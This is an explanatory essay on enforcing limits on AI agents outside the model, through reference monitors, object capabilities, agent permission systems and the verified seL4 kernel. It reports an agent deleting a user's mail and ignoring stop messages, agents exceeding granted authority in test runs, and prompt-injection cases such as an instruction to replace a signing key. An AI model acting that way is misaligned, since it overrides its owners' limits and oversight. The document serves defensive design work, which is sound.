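# Enforcing limits on AI agents outside the model: object capabilities and verified separation kernels

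## What it means to put a limit outside the model

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model receives the result and chooses again. The agent acts through tools, which are functions it can ask the software to run, such as sending mail, editing a file or paying an invoice. In a robot or a chemical plant, these actions operate actuators, the motors and valves that turn a software command into a physical effect. People who deploy agents usually want a few limits to hold whatever the model does, such as a maximum sum the agent may pay suppliers. They can put such a limit in the model itself, by instruction or training, or in an enforcement layer, which is software or hardware around the model that allows or refuses each action and that the model cannot modify. Most of the ideas for building such a layer come from the operating-system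 security of the 1970s.

### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes how a developer's program turns that text into actions. The program sends the model a message along with a description of each tool and the arguments it takes. The model replies with a final answer or with a structured request, for example the name of a payment tool, a payee and an amount. The program runs the operation with those arguments, adds the result to the conversation as text and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model stops making requests. The model receives the tool's description and results, but never its code.

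The program that does all this is called the harness. Under the definition in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), it also controls what the model sees, where memory and files are stored, and when a run has to stop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where one user message can trigger hundreds of tool calls.

So every effect an agent has on the world passes through ordinary code that could have declined to produce it. Brooker, in *Agent Safety is a Box*, builds his case on this: running the model changes nothing until something acts on the output, so the place to control an agent is where it acts. (Brooker is an engineer at Amazon Web Services, which sells a product of the kind he recommends.)

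But some requests can do much more than others. A payment tool does one thing per call, while a shell tool runs any program the model writes. The harness receives one request, but the program can open hundreds of files and network connections. Limiting those requires a check in the operating system or beneath it.

### A rule in the prompt and a rule in the path

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her own mailbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and, as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, in which the harness replaces a long conversation with a summary so that it fits in the model's context window, the most text the model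 can take in at once. According to Yue, the summary left out the instruction. The agent started deleting mail and continued despite several messages telling it to stop. Fortune (2026) reported that Yue found the experience humbling.

This could happen without any malfunction in the harness. Bolin explains that Codex also compacts conversations automatically once they pass a threshold. Yue's rule existed only as a sentence in the conversation, which the harness rewrites during compaction.

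Keeping the sentence in the model's context would not have been enough either. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes an October 2026 study in which researchers at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon found that, in 19.2 per cent of test runs, agents acted outside the authority their users had granted. Even a tenth of that rate in everyday office work would be far too high for anything that moves money. The article also recounts that when Yue asked her agent whether it remembered the rule, it answered that it did and had broken it. That reply is poor evidence, because her question had just put the rule back into the model's context.

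Training has a deeper effect than a prompt and can't be lost when the context is summarized, but it still only influences which outputs are likely. Anthropic's engineering account *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) groups prompts, classifiers and changes to training together because they affect what an agent "tends to do", while a boundary in its environment fixes what it can reach. Codex has both kinds of limit. Its harness puts a message in the conversation that tells the model which folders it may write to, and a sandbox separately confines the shell tool. The sandbox confines the shell even if the message is removed, but if the sandbox is removed, the limit depends on the model following the message.

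Brooker's example of a limit placed between an agent and the system it acts on is a shop's refund agent. Suppose the software between the agent and the payment system allows no refund above the purchase price and only one refund per order. The agent can then refund at most the total that customers have paid, whatever anyone persuades the model to do. That limit is reliable but large, and it doesn't ensure that the agent refunds the right people. The limit also depends on the rule's exact wording. Brooker's sample policy allows refunds below 500 but doesn't count them, so by itself it limits the size of each refund but not the total. To enforce one refund per order, the software needs a record of past refunds that the agent cannot edit.

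Instructions and training are still useful, although they cannot guarantee that an agent will never do something. Brooker grants that they make agents succeed much more often, and Anthropic treats them as one of several overlapping defences. They also cover things that nobody has managed to write down as a rule.

### Prompt injection

An agent reads text that its owner did not write, and some of it may be hostile. Prompt injection is text that an agent reads as data but obeys as an instruction. It might be in a web page, a support ticket or an email the agent has been asked to summarise. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) puts it in the same family as SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Programmers dealt with SQL injection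 by fixing the structure of a query before inserting the user's input, so that the database could no longer run the input as a command. That fix needs a formal grammar, and natural language has none that marks where data ends and instructions begin. A language model also receives everything it reads in a single stream.

Developers have greatly reduced the success rate of these attacks. Anthropic reports that on one standard test, attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 model worked in about 0.1 per cent of single attempts, rising to between 5 and 6 per cent after a hundred attempts that adapted to earlier failures. Narisetty and colleagues cite higher rates for the older Opus 4.5 in coding work, at 4.7 per cent after one attempt and 63 per cent after a hundred. The tests differ, so the two models are hard to compare, and newer models may do better still. But in both cases the rate rises with repeated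 attempts, and an attacker can easily send another email.

Narisetty and colleagues conclude that prompt injection into an agent with tools is an authorization problem. A successful injection makes a chatbot produce bad text, but it can make an agent take actions with whatever permissions the agent holds. Those permissions are ordinary software that an engineer can change.

### What the check has to be like

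The standard account of such a check dates from 1972, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and had to assume that some of them would write programs to attack it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed what he called a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. One can picture the list as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might use, and the permitted operations (read, write, execute) in each cell. Anderson set three requirements for this mechanism.

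- The mechanism must be tamperproof. If a program can alter the check, the check is worth nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough that people can analyse and test it completely. Otherwise nobody can know that the first two requirements hold.

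Anderson then applied them to a real system, a Honeywell 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory, and that check was sound. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off. The operating system could not itself serve as the reference monitor, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and people who had tried to break into it had succeeded.

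Codex has a similar gap. Bolin notes that its sandbox applies to its own shell tool, and that tools users add from other sources have to supply their own safeguards. Some requests therefore never go through the sandbox, however good it is.

The second requirement involves the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for a limit to hold. A component is "trusted" here only in the sense that the limit fails if the component does. The purpose of an enforcement layer is to keep the model out of this set. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating the model the way an operating system treats an untrusted user, with the software around it acting as the kernel, the operating system's privileged core. It finds that many agents of the OpenClaw type fall well short of this, because the model, the code that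 runs its tools, its memory and its access to files all sit inside one zone of trust, and much of the security policy is advice in text files that later text can override.

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder turned this kind of thinking into design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since the permission may have changed. Least privilege means that each program should run with only the permissions its job needs. This limits the damage from a mistake and shortens the list of programs to examine when something goes wrong.

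Their simplest example shows how a mechanism can protect itself. A hardware register holds a base *b* and a length *n*, and the processor lets the running program access memory address *a* only if *b* ≤ *a* < *b* + *n*. A program that could change these numbers could escape its limits, so the hardware accepts new values only from one supervisor program, which is stored in memory outside the other programs' ranges.

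People usually run an agent under their own account, which violates least privilege because the agent can then do whatever they can do. Permission that a program has because of who runs it, whether or not the task needs it, is called ambient authority. For example, an agent summarising a newsletter under a finance manager's account can also make payments, and a prompt injection in the newsletter could misuse that authority.

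Anderson stated that his scheme assumed the system knows who its users are, nobody can get at the equipment or the communication lines, and the hardware works. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that people who concentrate on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat may come to trust the whole system too much.

### An invoice agent and a robot arm

Two imaginary agents make these ideas easier to test. The first is an office agent that reads a shared mailbox, matches incoming invoices with purchase orders, and asks a payment tool to pay them. Its owner wants it to pay only suppliers on an approved list, and no more than €5,000 per invoice and €20,000 per day.

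The model can alter anything it writes: its reasoning, its plan, its draft replies, and a file of notes that it keeps from one day to the next. Anthropic points out that an injection in such a file comes back every time the agent starts, so the enforcement layer should treat the agent's own notes as no more trustworthy than a stranger's email. The model must not be able to alter the two caps, the running total for the day, the code of the payment tool, the credentials for the bank, or the supplier list with its account numbers. If the agent could update the supplier list whenever a supplier wrote in about a new bank account, anyone who can send a convincing email could change an account number, and the payment check would still run correctly but with the wrong number. A real office would be tempted to allow these updates because suppliers do change banks and it would be convenient to have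 the agent record the changes.

The second agent is a robot arm that packs boxes near people. Its planner is a learned model that takes camera images and a goal and outputs target positions, which a conventional controller turns into motor commands. The limit is that the tip of the arm must never move faster than a quarter of a metre per second while someone is inside a marked zone.

Here the model can alter its plan, the targets it emits, its description of the scene and any map of the workspace that it saves. It must not be able to alter the speed limit, the controller code that applies it, the circuit that cuts power to the motors, or the sensor readings the check relies on. If the controller learns that a person is present from the planner's own reading of the camera image, the planner is back in the trusted computing base, however well the rest of the code works. A row of light beams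 along the edge of the zone can detect the person without relying on the planner. Refusing a payment in the office leaves the money where it was, but refusing a command to an arm in mid-swing leaves a heavy object moving, so the layer needs a safe action to take instead and has to take it in time.

Two kinds of system are meant to keep the model away from things it must not alter. In an object-capability system, a program can affect a thing only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable reference that names the thing and grants the right to use it. A separation kernel is a small operating-system core that splits one machine into partitions and lets them communicate only along the routes in its configuration. Which limits on the invoice agent and the arm could these systems enforce, and what would have to be true of the hardware, the rules and the people who write them?

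## The case for giving an agent only object capabilities

Ambient authority was a problem long before there were AI agents. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), a doctoral thesis on secure programming, uses the card game Solitaire as an example. The game needs only a window, some memory, the player's mouse clicks and one file for the score. But it can also delete any file the player can delete, and search the player's mail for information to sell. Solitaire probably does neither, but an attacker who finds the right bug in it can do both. An agent running under its owner's account is in the same position, except that an attacker can use prompt injection to misuse the agent's access without finding a bug.

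The common remedy is to run the program in a sandbox, with a list written beforehand of what it may use. Miller objects that people often can't write the right list in advance, because a program's needs change as it runs. They end up with a list that allows too much, or too little for the program to do its job. Advocates of object capabilities would start the program with almost no permissions and pass it each one along with the request that needs it.

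### Names and references

Two Unix commands for copying a file show the difference. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the shell gives the program two strings, and the program opens the files with those names. To do this for any name the user might type, it needs permission to open all of the user's files. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens the two files and passes the program two file descriptors, which are entries in a table that the operating system keeps for that one program. Unix still gives `cat` all of the user's permissions, but `cat` could do this job with only the right to read the first file and write to the second.

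Like those descriptors, a capability both identifies an object and carries the right to use it, so a program can refer only to objects it can use.

In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) dispute the common belief that this design makes no difference. The belief starts from the access matrix, which Butler Lampson described in 1971 as a table of permissions with programs as rows and the things they might use as columns. The table can be stored by columns, which gives each file an access-control list of the users who may open it, or by rows, which gives each program a list of capabilities. The two seem equivalent because the cells are the same. Miller and colleagues argue that the table leaves out how a program picks out a file and how the cells change over time. With access-control lists, a program supplies a name and the system looks up whether the user may open that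 file, so the program never chooses which permission it is using. The rows in such a system are usually user accounts, because administrators can't keep lists of programs that start and stop all day. In a capability system each running program has its own row, so one person's agent can start several sub-agents and give each the different permissions it needs.

### Hardy's compiler

The best-known argument for joining names and permissions comes from an accident around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Hardy recounts the accident in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) as a "nearly true story" with inessential details changed.

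Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded which language features customers used, in a statistics file in the same directory, so Tymshare gave it a licence to write files there. SYSX also held the billing records, in a file called BILL. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and a customer who had learned the name BILL gave it to the compiler. The customer's permissions did not cover BILL, but the compiler's licence did, so the operating system opened the file and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

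Hardy explains the problems with the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but some customers might have good reason to write there, and the programmers had written the output code before anyone had thought of the name SYSX. It could refuse only BILL, but then someone would have to change the compiler for each new sensitive file. Tymshare did add a system call that let the compiler choose between its own permission and the customer's when it opened a file. This soon proved too narrow, because some applications had more than two sources of permission and some permissions had nothing to do with files. The last time Hardy wrote out the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

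The compiler was a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. With capabilities, Tymshare would have given the compiler a reference to the statistics file, and the customer would have passed it a reference to the output file. A customer without a reference to the billing file could not have passed one, and typing BILL would have had no effect because the compiler would no longer open files by name.

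A payment tool can fail in the same way. If it holds the company's bank login and accepts any account number as text, an email that gets the model to pass an account number to the tool can direct money to that account, and the bank receives a valid login.

Miller and colleagues grant that no security model can prevent bad programs. A deputy that holds several capabilities still has to keep track of what each one is for. The compiler could do this with two variables, but a language model, which receives everything in a single stream, is much less reliable at it.

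### How far a reference can spread

Capabilities predate Hardy's accident. In the 1960s, Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn designed a supervisor at MIT that gave each computation its own list of capabilities. *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Henry Levy's 1984 history of capability machines, describes how the supervisor let a program create an inferior computation, copy a capability into its list with whatever access rights the program specified, and later delete that capability.

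Miller's model applies the same idea to objects, small pieces of code with private data that act on each other only by sending messages. An object can send a message only along a reference it holds, and holding the reference is all the permission it needs. The language or operating system keeps references separate from ordinary data, so no program can make one by guessing a number. (C++ fails this test because it lets a program turn an integer into a pointer.) An object B can then come to hold a reference to an object C in only four ways:

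- B already holds it when the system starts.
- B creates C.
- Another object that holds a reference to C creates B and gives B that reference at birth.
- Another object that holds references to both B and C sends B a message containing the reference to C.

These rules limit how far authority can spread, which Miller summarizes as "only connectivity begets connectivity". Suppose the objects start in two groups with no references between them. A new object is connected only to its creator and to things its creator could already refer to, so it belongs to its creator's group. When an object passes B a reference to C, it connects B to C, but it already had references to both, so all three were already in the same group. No step can join the two groups, so they stay separate however long the programs run.

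This argument holds for a model of any ability because it does not depend on what the programs compute. But it assumes that programs influence each other only through references, and Miller deliberately leaves out covert channels such as timing.

A useful agent needs some connection to things that matter. If a single object is the only link between the agent and the bank, that object's code determines what passes between them, so a reviewer can concentrate on that code. Miller distinguishes permission, which is a direct right to use something, from authority, which is everything a program can cause, including through others. A program without permission to write the password file still has authority to write it if another program will write whatever it requests there. A list of who holds which reference therefore understates what an agent can do. The diagram of dots and lines gives a safe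 but usually loose upper bound on authority. Getting a tighter bound requires reading the code of the objects in between.

### Weaker references, revocation and membranes

A plain capability lets its holder indefinitely send an object any message that object accepts. To grant less, a programmer creates another object that allows less and hands over a reference to that one instead, a technique called attenuation. For example, a read-only mailbox is an object that holds a reference to the real mailbox and passes on requests to list and read messages, but has no delete operation.

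Revocation works in a similar way, using a design that David Redell described in 1974 and Miller calls a caretaker. The owner's code creates two objects that share a switch. One is a forwarder, which passes every request to the mailbox while the switch is on, and the other is a control that turns the switch off. The agent gets the forwarder and the owner keeps the control. If the agent has passed the forwarder to a sub-agent, turning off the switch also cuts off the sub-agent. With this design, Summer Yue could have stopped her agent from deleting mail even if the model didn't cooperate.

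Miller and colleagues argue that access in capability systems can be revoked, though critics have said it can't. They accept that nobody can take away the agent's reference, but that reference can be to a forwarder, which passes the agent's requests on to the resource. Revoking access disables the forwarder, so the agent still holds it but can't use it to reach the resource.

But a caretaker doesn't wrap the references that pass through it. If the agent asks for the latest message, the mailbox might return a reference to a message object that has its own reply function. That reference bypasses the forwarder, so the agent could still send replies after the owner had turned the forwarder off. A membrane prevents this by wrapping every reference that crosses it, in either direction, in its own forwarder, with one switch controlling all the forwarders. Plain data crosses unwrapped because nobody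 can revoke data that a program has already read.

Any program can put such wrappers around references it holds without asking an administrator, and it can wrap other wrappers too. An agent could give a sub-agent temporary access to a mailbox that is already read-only, and both limits would apply. Miller sees this as an advantage over adding each new rule to the operating system, because a mistake in a caretaker exposes only what that caretaker can reach, while a mistake in the operating system exposes everyone.

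Agents that write and run their own code need one more rule, which Miller calls loader isolation. Whoever loads a piece of code must supply every reference it starts with. Miller compares code loaded this way to a pocket calculator from a manufacturer the buyer doesn't trust. The calculator may get sums wrong, but it can't send the buyer's figures to the manufacturer because it has no wires coming out of it. Similarly, a harness could load a model-written script for adding up invoices and give the script only the figures. Java breaks the rule because loaded code can reach certain system classes by name, and some of these grant authority that the loader didn't supply.

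Hardened JavaScript is an attempt to make JavaScript follow the object-capability rule. It freezes the built-in objects that all code shares and runs each piece of code in a compartment, where the only global names are harmless built-ins and whatever the compartment's creator put there. The open-source Endo project builds on it. If an agent acts by writing JavaScript, the harness grants it authority by placing ordinary objects in its compartment. The language enforces the limit as the code runs, because a network or file function that nobody supplied has no name in the compartment. The trusted computing base then includes the JavaScript engine and the hardening code.

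### A payment object for the invoice agent

The invoice agent may pay only approved suppliers, with caps of €5,000 per invoice and €20,000 per day. To enforce these limits with capabilities, set-up code that the model can't change could log in to the bank and create a ledger object that holds the connection and the day's running total. The code would then create one small object for each approved supplier, containing the supplier's account number and a reference to the ledger. The agent would receive only the supplier objects, each of which accepts one kind of message, a request to pay a given amount for a given invoice.

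Many harmful requests now can't be expressed. The agent can't ask for a transfer to a new account, because no message has a field for an account number. It also can't change a supplier's details, raise a cap, reset the running total or look at the company's other accounts. Even if an injected email convinces the model that a supplier has moved banks, the agent has no way to submit the new account number.

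The agent can, however, request a payment of €6,000, because an amount is plain data and the agent can write any number. The supplier object has to refuse the request. The restriction on payees follows from which references the agent holds, while the caps depend on code that compares numbers. If two €2,000 payments arrive together when the day's total is €18,000, each might pass its check before the other is recorded, and the total would reach €22,000. The ledger must therefore finish one payment before it starts the next. Miller treats this kind of interference as part of the same problem as access control, and a large part of the thesis is about it.

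The bank password has to stay inside the ledger object because, in Miller's model, knowledge is the only limit on access to data. If the agent read the password in a configuration file, it could put the password in an email, and no membrane could take it back.

The agent could still pay a forged invoice in the name of an approved supplier, up to the caps. The owner could reduce this risk by giving the agent a separate object for each open purchase order. Each object would pay only that order's supplier, only once, and no more than the ordered amount.

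Language models add a complication that Miller did not have to consider. A model produces only text, so it can't hold a reference the way a program does. It writes something like "pay supplier 7", and the harness has to find the object. The design can still work, because a Unix program also refers to its open files by small numbers. Whether it does depends on where the harness looks up the number. If the harness uses a table that belongs to this agent and contains only what the agent has received, "supplier 7" refers to nothing unless the table has a seventh entry. If it uses a list of every account the company can pay, the agent can again name things it has no right to use.

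The robot arm's planner would hold a reference to a motion object that accepts target positions, but not to the motor drivers, so it could not bypass the controller. The speed limit would still depend on the controller's arithmetic and on the sensor that detects people.

### Four designs for agents

Several designs from 2026 apply these ideas to tool calls. They keep less of the original model than their vocabulary suggests.

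*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) introduces CapScope, a system for coding agents. In CapScope, a capability is a pair (*e*, φ), where *e* is a kind of effect (read, write or execute) and φ is a test on the arguments, such as whether a file is inside a certain folder. The harness allows a tool call only if the calling agent has a capability with the right effect whose test accepts the arguments. Each agent has its own store of capabilities outside the model's context, and the harness checks it just before each call.

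Before the agent reads any file, a separate model call uses the user's request and the project's file names to predict which permissions the task will need. Ordinary code validates the prediction and freezes it as a ceiling. The main agent proposes a set of permissions for each sub-agent it starts, and the harness drops any that the ceiling doesn't cover. In the paper's main example, one sub-agent runs the tests and another edits the source code. The test output contains an injected instruction to replace a signing key in an ordinary source file. The sub-agent that reads the instruction has no write permission, so the harness refuses the edit. A single policy for the whole task would have allowed it, because the task requires writing to source files.

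Bouras and colleagues call CapScope a reference monitor "rather than an object-capability system" because the model still names files with strings. CapScope also departs from Miller's rules on delegation. A main agent limited to reading can still give a sub-agent permission to write, whereas an object in Miller's model can pass on only references that it holds and can use itself. An injection that reaches the main agent can therefore influence which permissions the agent hands out, though never beyond the ceiling. CapScope also still needs a sandbox underneath, because a permitted command such as running the tests executes whatever code the project contains.

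*AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) represents authority as a signed token. It is built for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to tools. A policy engine issues each token for one agent, session, action and resource, with an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. A gateway in front of the tool checks the signature and the limits before it forwards the call. In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. The policy engine does not issue that token if the recipient's name came only from untrusted text.

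An agent can delegate a token, but only in a weaker form. If the original has action *a*, resource *r*, call budget *b*, expiry *e* and remaining delegation depth *d*, the new one must satisfy

*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, *d*′ < *d*.

Because the depth falls at every step, every chain of delegation must end. A token is a string of bits, so it can be copied anywhere text can go, which is a known weakness of capabilities stored as data. AgentCap therefore ties each token to one agent and session, so that a copy is useless to anyone else. But AgentCap's budget only counts calls, and its policy language has no field for a maximum amount, so the invoice agent's €5,000 cap would have to go in the payment tool.

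*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the capability from the user's authenticated request. The capability covers a purpose, a resource, arguments, a budget, an expiry time and a delegation depth, and model-generated text can't create or widen it. Just before a tool runs, PACE freezes the call's arguments, uses a description of the tool to work out the call's effects, and compares each effect with the capability. A second check traces whether untrusted content could have influenced the call. The proofs cover a strict version of PACE, but Li and colleagues tested a looser one. The looser version can restore a call that the influence check blocked if the capability check approved it, and it can send a repaired call without checking it again.

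Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* describes a design from Cloudflare, a network security company, that aims to reduce an agent's permissions so that each decision requires less judgment. When a task starts, the system takes an approved template for that kind of task and removes any permissions that the person or service making the request does not have. The system enforces this limit both in the harness and on the network connections that leave it, and can only tighten it from there. For instance, if the agent reads protected data, the system can withhold the response until every enforcement point has confirmed that it has closed the routes to outside addresses. Silverlock accepts that a coarse version of this will also block harmless work.

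Miller's rules govern how authority spreads from a program's initial references, but someone still has to choose those references. CapScope uses a model's prediction to choose them, AgentCap relies on a policy author, PACE uses the wording of the request, and Cloudflare's design uses a template. The invoice agent must start with references to suppliers. Because suppliers change banks, a person or program other than the agent must hold the reference for editing their account numbers.

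## The case for proving the enforcement layer correct

The invoice agent's €5,000 cap depends on a comparison in the payment object. It also depends on the JavaScript engine to keep the agent's code away from the ledger, and on the operating system to keep other programs out of the engine's memory. A bug in the engine or the operating system could remove the cap without any change to the comparison. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, estimates that a mainstream operating system has tens of millions of lines of code and that software usually has one to three bugs per thousand lines, so such a system has thousands of bugs.

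Testing finds some flaws, but it covers only the cases the testers tried, and an attacker or a very able agent can try others. People who favour proof want the code that enforces a limit to be small enough that they can prove mathematically that it follows its specification in every case. Anderson had already asked for a check small enough to analyse completely. In the systems described here, a computer also checks the analysis.

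### Separate machines inside one machine

The security kernels that the US military commissioned in the 1970s enforced a single policy across the whole computer, under which information could flow only from lower classifications to higher ones. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) describes how ordinary jobs conflicted with this policy. A print spooler needs the highest clearance because it reads everyone's files. But the policy then stops it from deleting a file with a lower classification after printing it, because deleting counts as writing to a lower level. Designers therefore exempted the spooler, along with backup programs and parts of the network software. Each exempt program became part of the trusted computing base, but nobody had defined what requirements it had to meet.

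Rushby proposed designing such a system as if every component had its own computer, with cables only between components that need to communicate. One example is a device that encrypts traffic between a host computer and a network. A "red" component handles unencrypted data from the host and a "black" component handles the network, with an encryption unit between them. Red also has to send black some packet headers unencrypted, so a second cable bypasses the encryption unit. Red's software is too large to verify and might send user data down the bypass, so Rushby puts a small program called a censor on that cable to check that the traffic looks like legitimate headers.

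Nobody has to trust red in this design if the censor works and there are no other cables. A language model could take red's place, because it is also too complex to verify and a small program can check everything it sends. Rushby claims that a fairly simple censor can reduce leaks to an acceptable level, not that it can stop them all.

A separation kernel lets all these components share one processor by running each in a partition that it cannot distinguish from a private machine. The kernel contains no rules about printing or encryption; those rules stay in components such as the censor.

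Rushby's example of a working separation kernel ran on a PDP-11/34 minicomputer at a British government laboratory and took up about 5,000 words of memory, including its data. Each partition had a fixed region of memory, and each device belonged permanently to one partition. The designers banned direct memory access, which lets a device read and write memory without going through the processor's checks. They also left out scheduling, so a partition ran until it gave up the processor. That was acceptable in a machine with a single function, but under the same rule a robot's planner could keep the processor forever.

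It is hard to prove that the configured routes are the only ones, so Rushby first cuts them. If partitions A and B communicate through a shared object *X*, he replaces *X* with *X*₁ wherever A uses it and with *X*₂ wherever B uses it, so messages no longer get through. If A and B are now completely isolated, *X* was the only route between them. Rushby admits that a proof about an altered system may look suspicious, but the alteration only renames objects, so people can work out all its consequences.

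The proof of isolation uses a function for each partition that picks out the part of the machine's state which that partition can perceive. Call two of these functions RED and BLACK, and suppose that the kernel performs an operation for the red partition, taking the machine from state *s* to state *t*. Then

RED(*t*) = *op*(RED(*s*)) and BLACK(*t*) = BLACK(*s*),

where *op* is the operation that red would have performed on a machine of its own. Red gets exactly the result it would have got there, and black perceives no change. Four more conditions cover devices and the order of operations. For example, activity by another partition's device must leave RED(*s*) as it was, and the output of red's own devices must depend only on RED(*s*). Rushby (1982), in *Proof of Separability*, develops these conditions into a full method of verification.

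### How seL4 controls memory, devices and messages

seL4 is a kernel of about 10,000 to 12,000 lines, from a research group in Sydney to which Heiser belongs. Its designers left out everything that can run as an ordinary program, including file systems, network software and device drivers. What remains is mainly memory protection, threads, messages, interrupts and control over processor time. Size matters a great deal here because, according to Heiser, the effort of verification grows with the square of the size of the specification.

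Every operation on a page of memory, a thread or a communication channel requires a capability, which the kernel stores where programs cannot write. When the machine starts, the kernel gives one initial program capabilities for all free memory. That program can turn a block of memory into any of these objects and give other programs capabilities for them. The kernel sets aside no further memory for itself. To have the kernel create something, a program must supply memory from its own share, so it can't use up memory that another program needs.

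Drivers are ordinary programs too. A driver operates a device by reading and writing its control registers, which appear as memory addresses, and a program can't access them without a capability for that page of memory. Similarly, two programs can communicate directly only if someone has given them capabilities for a shared channel or shared memory. An owner can pass on a weaker copy of a capability and later revoke it, along with any copies made from it. In Miller's designs a programmer has to build a forwarding object to do this, whereas seL4 has revocation built in.

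seL4 can serve as a separation kernel if the initial program divides up the memory, devices and channels and then leaves the division alone. It can also support systems that change as they run, in which case someone has to show that the changes are safe.

### What the theorems state

The proofs connect a mathematical specification of the kernel to the code that runs. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* lists five main properties:

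- Functional correctness: the C code does what the specification describes and nothing else.
- Binary correctness: the compiled machine code does what the C code does.
- Integrity: a program cannot change data without authorization.
- Availability: a program cannot interfere with another program's access to its resources.
- Confidentiality: a program cannot learn information from another program without authorization.

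Researchers finished the proof of functional correctness in July 2009. Heiser puts the effort at 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C. The theorem rules out classes of error such as buffer overflows, because the specification contains no such behaviour. The binary proof removes the compiler from the trusted computing base. That is a big gain because the compiler is many times larger than the kernel and might translate ambiguous C differently from how the people who wrote the proof interpreted it.

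But functionally correct code can still be insecure if its specification is bad. A kernel that let every program write anywhere would be functionally correct if its specification allowed that. The integrity, availability and confidentiality theorems are therefore about the specification, and they carry over to the code because the code does only what the specification allows.

Secrets can leak even when a program has no read access to them, as microkerneldude's *seL4 integrity enforcement proved for RISC-V* (2021) notes. For instance, a program might infer something from a change that another program caused in the kernel's own data. The confidentiality theorem rules out this kind of leak through storage, but not leaks through timing. It also applies only between scheduling domains, which are groups of programs that the kernel runs in separate time slots, so it gives no guarantee if the invoice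 agent and the bank password are in the same domain.

The Foundation reports no functional defect in the verified code since 2009, although people have found defects in code the proofs don't cover, including start-up code. The Foundation promotes seL4, but it also quotes independent evidence about proofs of this kind. Researchers tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and spent six years of processor time on CompCert, a compiler with a functional correctness proof. As of early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they had tested in which they could not find any incorrect output code.

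### The 2026 proofs

Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the original seL4 verification, completed two proofs in 2026, both announced in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. By late July it had proved functional correctness on RISC-V processors for the mixed-criticality version of the kernel, which adds strict limits on processor time. The foundation's *Development Roadmap* had scheduled that proof for the third quarter of 2027. Later in 2026 the company proved confidentiality on 64-bit Arm, where it had already proved functional correctness and integrity.

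The Arm work had to account for data that stays in the processor when the kernel switches from one program to another. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Ryan Barry of Proofcraft gives floating-point registers as an example. The kernel may leave one program's numbers in these registers after another program starts, and the proof has to show that the new program can't learn them. Barry writes that this required new proof techniques.

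The proven theorems still vary with the processor and the version of seL4. The table combines these announcements with the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, which lists where the binary proof applies. A dash means none of these sources lists a completed proof.

| Version of seL4 | Functional correctness | Binary correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality |
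|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit Arm | yes | – | yes | yes (2026) |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality | yes (2026) | – | – | – |
| 64-bit x86 | yes | – | – | – |

Many servers that could run an office agent have x86 processors, for which the list includes only a proof of functional correctness. A robot needs the limits on processor time, but the version that has them lacks the security theorems. All these results also depend on assumptions about the hardware, the start-up code and the devices.

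### The robot arm in two partitions

To enforce the robot arm's speed limit on seL4, a builder could run the learned planner in one partition and a small program, the limiter, in another. The limiter would hold the only capability for the motor controller's registers, and the capability for the light beams that detect a person. The planner would hold capabilities for its own memory, the camera and a channel for sending target positions.

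Suppose the limiter runs every 20 milliseconds. Each time, it reads the beams and the positions of the joints, takes the latest target and works out the next position to send to the motors. If *x* is the current position of the tip and *x*′ the next one, then while the zone is occupied the limiter requires

|*x*′ − *x*| ≤ 0.25 m/s × 0.02 s = 5 mm.

If the target is further away, the limiter moves the tip 5 millimetres towards it. If no new target arrives, the limiter brings the arm to a controlled stop. It applies the speed limit to any target the planner sends, including one chosen to cause harm.

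The integrity theorem shows that the planner cannot change the number 0.25, alter the limiter's code or write to the motor registers, however able the model is. Somebody still has to check that the planner never received a capability for the motors. Builders can describe a fixed system in a file that lists each partition, its memory and its channels. *Verifying the seL4 Microkit* (Weibel, Kocsis and colleagues, 2024) reports an automated proof that links such a file to a formal description of seL4 access rights. A reviewer can therefore check whether the planner has access to the motors by reading a short file instead of the planner's code.

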